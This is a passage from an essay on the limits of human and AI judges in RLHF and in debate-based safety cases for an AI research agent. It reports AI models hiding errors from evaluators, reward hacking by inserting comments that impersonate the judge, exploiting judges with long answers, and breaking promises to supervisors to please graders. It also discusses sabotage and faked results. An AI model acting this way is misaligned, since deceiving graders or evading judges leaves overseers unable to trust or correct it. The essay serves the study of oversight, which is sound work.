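If the developer knows that the evaluator thought the hand was holding the ball, the reward still shows that the evaluator values grasping. The developer can credit the reward to the grasp the evaluator thought they saw instead of to what the hand actually did.

Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations of software installation, giving the learner the simulated evaluator's exact beliefs. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it in three of the four. They attributed one of these successes to luck, because the feedback had not contained enough information. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether error messages were on or off, so the evaluator's choices cannot reveal how much they value each case, even to a learner with a perfect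 model of their beliefs.

A developer also can't realistically list an evaluator's beliefs about every event in a complex task, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features. In one of their examples, people judge pieces of code by four features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity (whether the code does its job). For each feature, the model multiplies how strongly the evaluator believes it is present by how much they care about it. The sum of these products is the evaluator's score for the code.

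Suppose an evaluator gives a program 3 for being valid and −10 for containing a vulnerability. If the evaluator overlooks the vulnerability in a valid program, it scores 3. If the evaluator never notices a vulnerability in any program, the scores contain no information about how much they dislike vulnerabilities, and a reward function that favours vulnerabilities fits the scores equally well. But if the evaluator notices the vulnerability in a second valid program, that program scores −7. Since validity is worth 3, the vulnerability must be worth −10. The developer can then correct the value of the first program from 3 to −7, even though the evaluator approved of it.

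To make this correction, the developer has to know that the evaluator overlooked the vulnerability in the first program. If the data contained only that program and others without vulnerabilities, a developer who wrongly assumed the evaluator had seen the flaw would conclude that the evaluator did not mind vulnerabilities at all.

Lang and Forré prove that the method recovers the evaluator's values if the developer knows which features matter, how strongly each is present in any output, and how strongly the evaluator believed each was present in the outputs they scored. The scored outputs also have to be varied enough, which is guaranteed if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations the evaluator believed they saw.

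The developer can use a larger set of features in place of the evaluator's exact list, as long as a linear formula converts the larger set into the evaluator's features and beliefs, and the scores still determine a single answer. Lang and Forré propose taking this set from the internal activity of a capable AI model, since researchers have found that such activity represents many human concepts in a roughly linear form. To represent the evaluator's beliefs, they suggest instructing the same model to think like a typical human evaluator.

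They describe this last step as the most speculative part of the proposal. The method uses a model's internal activity, but a model can imitate a person in what it writes without that activity changing to match. The proposal also needs an AI model that can detect flaws people miss and predict which ones they will miss. Before relying on it, a certifier would want those predictions tested on code that real evaluators had reviewed after someone planted flaws in it.

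### The reply that crude models work well enough

ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude were trained with RLHF or close variants of it, and they are useful to many people even though the Boltzmann model is a very crude description of the people who gave the feedback. One could argue that the worst-case theorems describe situations that rarely arise, and the Lunar Lander results and the tolerance for a wrong β both support this.

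That is good evidence for tasks whose results people can judge, such as rewriting a letter. It is much weaker for work they cannot check, because users often miss the same problems as the evaluators. In the installation example, customers who read only the log would also prefer the assistant that hides its errors, so their high ratings would seem to confirm the evaluators' mistaken judgment.

Training also makes rare mistakes more important, because an AI system trained on a learned reward searches for whatever scores highest, including outputs that score well only because evaluators misjudge them. Hong and colleagues have good reason to think that people's biases will not happen to fall on exactly the wrong actions, but training can find such mistakes even when nobody designed them, as it did with the evaluator's mistake about the log.

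A certifier could ask the developer to check a random sample of the system's work in full, for instance by running the installed software, and compare the results with the evaluators' judgements. Full checks take a lot of work, so Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few of them with many quicker evaluations. The developer would have to repeat the checks after each round of training, because training can change how many failures the evaluators miss. Suppose evaluators catch every failure that appears in the log and miss every hidden one. They miss 5% of failures if the untrained assistant hides one in 20, but the same evaluators miss 100% if training teaches it to hide them all.

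## A safety case for AI debate that rests on human judges

When an AI system carries out a long research project, there may be nobody who can fully check even a sample of its work. Debate is meant for these cases. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who may know much less than either decides which is right. The developer then trains both systems, rewarding the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, on the theory that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, honest answers should win more often, and training should make the systems more honest.

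The judge can decide a debate without following the whole argument. Suppose one system reports that a new method trains models 20% faster, and the other denies it. The first divides its case into three parts: the comparison was fair, the timings were right, and the result was not a fluke. The second attacks the timings, and they keep dividing that part until they disagree about one line in a log file, which the judge reads. If a system lies about any part of its case, its opponent can be expected to attack that part.

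### The claims in the safety case

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out how a developer might use this method to argue that an AI system is safe. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. The argument has four main claims:

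| Claim | What it assumes about human judgement |
|---|---|
| 1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game nearly as well as possible | Nothing directly |
| 2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases | People's systematic errors are limited, and a simulated judge decides much as people would |
| 3. The error rate stays low after release because training continues | The judge is still reliable on new questions |
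| 4. So few errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome | The error rate in the earlier claims is correct |

Buhl and colleagues state the assumptions about judges under the second claim, but the third and fourth claims depend on them too. Even the first is of little use without a good judge, because an agent that plays perfectly against a judge with a blind spot will have learned to exploit it.

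The second claim compares debate with an imaginary process that works through every possible argument and asks a judge about each. The developer must show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and that the process is nearly always right. The judge matters for the second part. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out over training, so they worry only about systematic ones.

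The difference also affects the final check on the agent's paper, which has to pass several separate debates. If each judge independently accepts a false paper 20% of the time, the paper passes all five of five debates 0.03% of the time. If the judges accept it because they all misunderstand the same statistical test, five debates are no more likely to catch the error than one.

People cannot judge every debate in training, so an AI model simulates their judgments, which adds a second possible source of error. If people are wrong on 3% of questions and the simulated judge disagrees with them on 2%, the simulated judge could be wrong on up to 5%.

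Small errors in the estimated probabilities must also not change the final answer. The sketch relies on the form of debate in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, where one system breaks a claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how likely each is. Suppose a conclusion requires 20 independent claims to be true. If each has a 99% chance of being true, the conclusion has an 82% chance, but at 95% each, it has only a 36% chance. Buhl and colleagues do not yet have evidence that the questions they care about are free of this sensitivity.

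They suggest testing human judges with trial debates on questions with known answers. They list three weaknesses of this evidence: nobody knows how small the systematic error has to be, results from mathematics may not apply to questions without checkable answers, and people may have biases that researchers don't know about. They expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts to secure and conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques".

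### Experiments with human judges

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both with non-experts, as part of a study with 507 participants. Each participant chose between two statements about a little-known development in science or technology, read one exchange, and chose again. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge claims about the disease in 896 sessions.

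| Share of correct answers | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

In both experiments debate helped and a single adviser did not. But Carro and colleagues' percentages for debate come from 92 people, who started below the 50% they could have scored by guessing. With so few people, a final score of 57.6% is also compatible with guessing. The experiment is good evidence that debate moves people towards the truth, but not that it makes them reliable.

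More confident judgements were more accurate. When Carro and colleagues pooled their debate and group-discussion data and kept only judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%. A developer could apply the same cutoff, but that would discard nearly three quarters of all judgements, and a quarter of the rest would still be wrong.

Rahman and colleagues also found that only 49.3% of judges who began with the right answer kept it after a single adviser argued for the wrong one.

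*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring systematic error. The researchers gave 192 people four questions each on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants could question an AI model and knew that it was usually right. The model answered three out of four questions correctly, so anyone who simply accepted its answers would have scored 75%. The participants scored 71%. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. That half did better than the others when the model was wrong, but not significantly better overall.

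People's mistakes therefore partly depend on the AI's mistakes. This problem could get worse as AI systems improve, just as operators may watch a reliable car less closely.

Earlier results depended heavily on what the judge could see. Carro and colleagues report that short debates in 2022 did not help people answer reading-comprehension questions. Debate did help in later experiments, such as those in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), where the debaters could read a story hidden from the judge. That set-up tests the debaters' ability to bring out missing facts more than the judge's ability to spot bad reasoning.

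The safety case can't use any of these error rates directly, because the judges in these experiments read a whole short exchange, whereas in the sketch they would rule on one narrow question at the end of a long one. A narrow question, such as what a line in a log file says, may be much easier to judge, but Buhl and colleagues note that most experiments have used simple debates with little of this narrowing.

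### AI models in place of people

Researchers often replace the human judge with an AI model weaker than the debaters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes its AI judges as "stand-ins for human judges". A stand-in is a human model, so a developer has to show that it makes the same decisions as people, not just that it is similarly accurate. In the COVID-19 study, an ordinary AI judge was right 69.8% of the time after debate, compared with 70.1% for people. But two judges who are each wrong on 30% of yes-or-no questions could disagree on as many as 60% of them.

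Rahman and colleagues also told AI judges to adopt the backgrounds and beliefs of particular people. These judges were right 78.5% of the time, more often than the people they were imitating. This difference makes them worse evidence about people, even if they are better judges.

Carro and colleagues found that an AI stand-in for human judges responded to debate in the opposite direction from the humans. They told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief about each topic, as many of the human participants did. Its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debate, whereas debate corrected many more of the human judges' beliefs than it reversed. A developer who had tested only the AI judge might have concluded that debate entrenches false beliefs. The instructions may partly explain the drop, since they told the model both to keep its assigned view and to change it if the arguments were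 good enough.

Without assigned beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Panels of seven AI judges were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. When three copies of one model discussed a case, the only one with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while the only one with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time.

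Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for what separates good judges from bad ones. One AI system proposed solutions to programming and logic problems, and another criticised them. The criticism helped the judge in three of the five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarising them. They suggest testing for both conditions before use. This seems sensible for human judges too, although five combinations are too few to establish a rule.

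Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, change the debate so that the two systems work together to find the source of their disagreement and can change their positions. AI judges reached 62.1% accuracy with this method, compared with 49.2% with standard debate. But the method assumes that both systems are generally trying to be truthful, and a safety case against sabotage can't rely on that assumption.

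### A judge who does not change and still gets worse

Testing judges on past debates is useful only if later debates are similar. But training changes the debaters, just as it can teach the software-installing assistant to hide its errors. Suppose the judge accepts one wrong answer in 50, and training in effect tries 100 different versions of a wrong answer. If the judge's decisions on them are independent, there is an 87% chance that the judge will accept at least one and the system will be rewarded for it.

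Kenton, Janzer and colleagues measured this effect at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model on mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker AI judge, and set aside the true answers to check the judge's verdicts. When the model argued alone, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Among other tricks, it learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and these appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training.

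The researchers never changed the judge, so a test on the first day of training would have measured the same judge that later failed. This is an unusually clear case of policy-induced shift. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) likewise finds that a model trained on its own verdicts can learn to persuade without becoming more accurate.

Adding a critic kept the judge's decisions reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. However, the critic also learned to exploit the judge, winning almost every debate by writing at length when it had no word limit. The researchers limited it to 150 words, which may also prevent it from explaining a subtle error.

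An experiment on OpenAI's o3 suggests that the pressure builds up during training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of the model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents stating that its grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained another copy on documents stating the reverse. Both copies then faced coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

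| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's behaviour depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. The graders were automated, the trend was stronger on some tasks than others, and the experiment did not measure how often a grader was fooled. Still, the result is a reason to doubt judge tests that use debates from an early version of a system. The later version may try harder to please the judge, and so may find mistakes in the judge's reasoning that the earlier one never looked for.

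### What carries over from robots and roads

Some of the methods for validating predictors still apply. Testers can use new judges and new questions in every round, and count the judges as well as their judgements. They can also repeat the tests when the system changes, as the developers of a driverless car would after altering how it drives. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a judge's initial accuracy matters less than how fast it declines. A developer could therefore measure the judge's accuracy at regular points in training and stop training before it falls too far, provided no new trick spreads between measurements.

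The biggest difference is that debate training rewards a system for causing a judge's mistake. People react to a car, but nobody rewards the car for making them behave unpredictably. An allowance for ordinary reactions is therefore too small for debate, and testers need to look for the worst case. They could train a debater specifically to win with false answers and measure how often judges believe it. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe average cases, because their debaters argued for fixed statements.

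A robot arm can also stop when its prediction is unreliable. The closest equivalent in debate is to withhold the answer, as the method in the sketch does when small errors could change the result. But this works only if something reveals that the answer is doubtful. A mistaken reward also changes the system before anyone discovers the mistake. The developer can restore an earlier saved version, but has to know when the judge started to go wrong.

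A developer may never find out that a judge wrongly accepted a research result, whereas a robot arm's controller can log a missed prediction within half a second. The developer can therefore count the judge's mistakes only on questions with known answers, mixed in with the real ones.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) suggests measuring how often a check would pass a false claim separately from how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Planted errors could help measure both. But if the planted errors are easier to find than the system's own, the judge will look better than they are.

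*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more generally that safety cases for AI alignment have moved away from established practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries look for hazards throughout a system's life, while many of the AI arguments justify a system that already exists. The criticism is only partly fair to Buhl and colleagues, who plan for continued training and analyse how sabotage might happen. It applies better to the trial debates, which would have to be repeated for as long as the debaters keep improving.

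### Replies from supporters of debate

Supporters propose to handle distribution shift by continuing to train the agent after release. In the sketch, all of the agent's answers and actions go through debate, and the developer retrains the agent at short intervals. If a bad decision wastes at most £100 of computing time and retraining happens every 1,000 decisions, a new fault should cost no more than £100,000 before training corrects it. This is a good answer when the agent meets unfamiliar questions that the judge can still handle. But if the judge approves of the fault, retraining reinforces it, and the losses have no such limit.

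The second reply is to use debate only where a single error is tolerable. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as possible, then argue that sabotaging a research project would take many errors. The agent has no connection to the outside world, and resetting the data centre is meant to stop errors from building up between sessions. They also limit the agent's work to technical questions, where they expect people to be less biased, and suggest letting debaters block questions that people tend to get wrong.

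In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the DeepMind experiments, Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI models rather than people to do the judging, while people write the rules of the debate and audit the results. A single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), far too much for people to judge quickly. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also suspect that a model trained against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find the judge's flaws unless something like a debate opponent prevents it.

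Developers may well use debate this way, but the safety case would still depend on an assumption about people, in this case the auditors. A certifier would have to validate them as well as the AI judge, and they could share its blind spots. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that alignment relies on human judgement at every stage, including audits, and call the properties of that judgement "strikingly under-examined".

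Limiting the stakes is the more useful reply for a certifier, because it lets them calculate how accurate the judge must be. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions in a session and sabotage needs at least 20 bad ones. If errors are independent, an error rate of one in 400 keeps the chance of 20 or more errors below one in a million. But an agent bent on sabotage would choose when to act badly, so the errors would not be independent. To rule out sabotage, there must be at most 19 actions in the session where a false answer would win the debate.

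Testing for a rate of one in 400 is practical. If judges rejected 1,200 false answers without a mistake, and the cases were independent, the developer could be 95% confident that they accept fewer than one in 400 false answers. At the 11 minutes per case that Rahman and colleagues' judges took, the test would take 220 hours, and a developer could repeat it at each stage of training. It is harder to find 1,200 answers that are known to be false and are as persuasive as anything the latest debater can produce.
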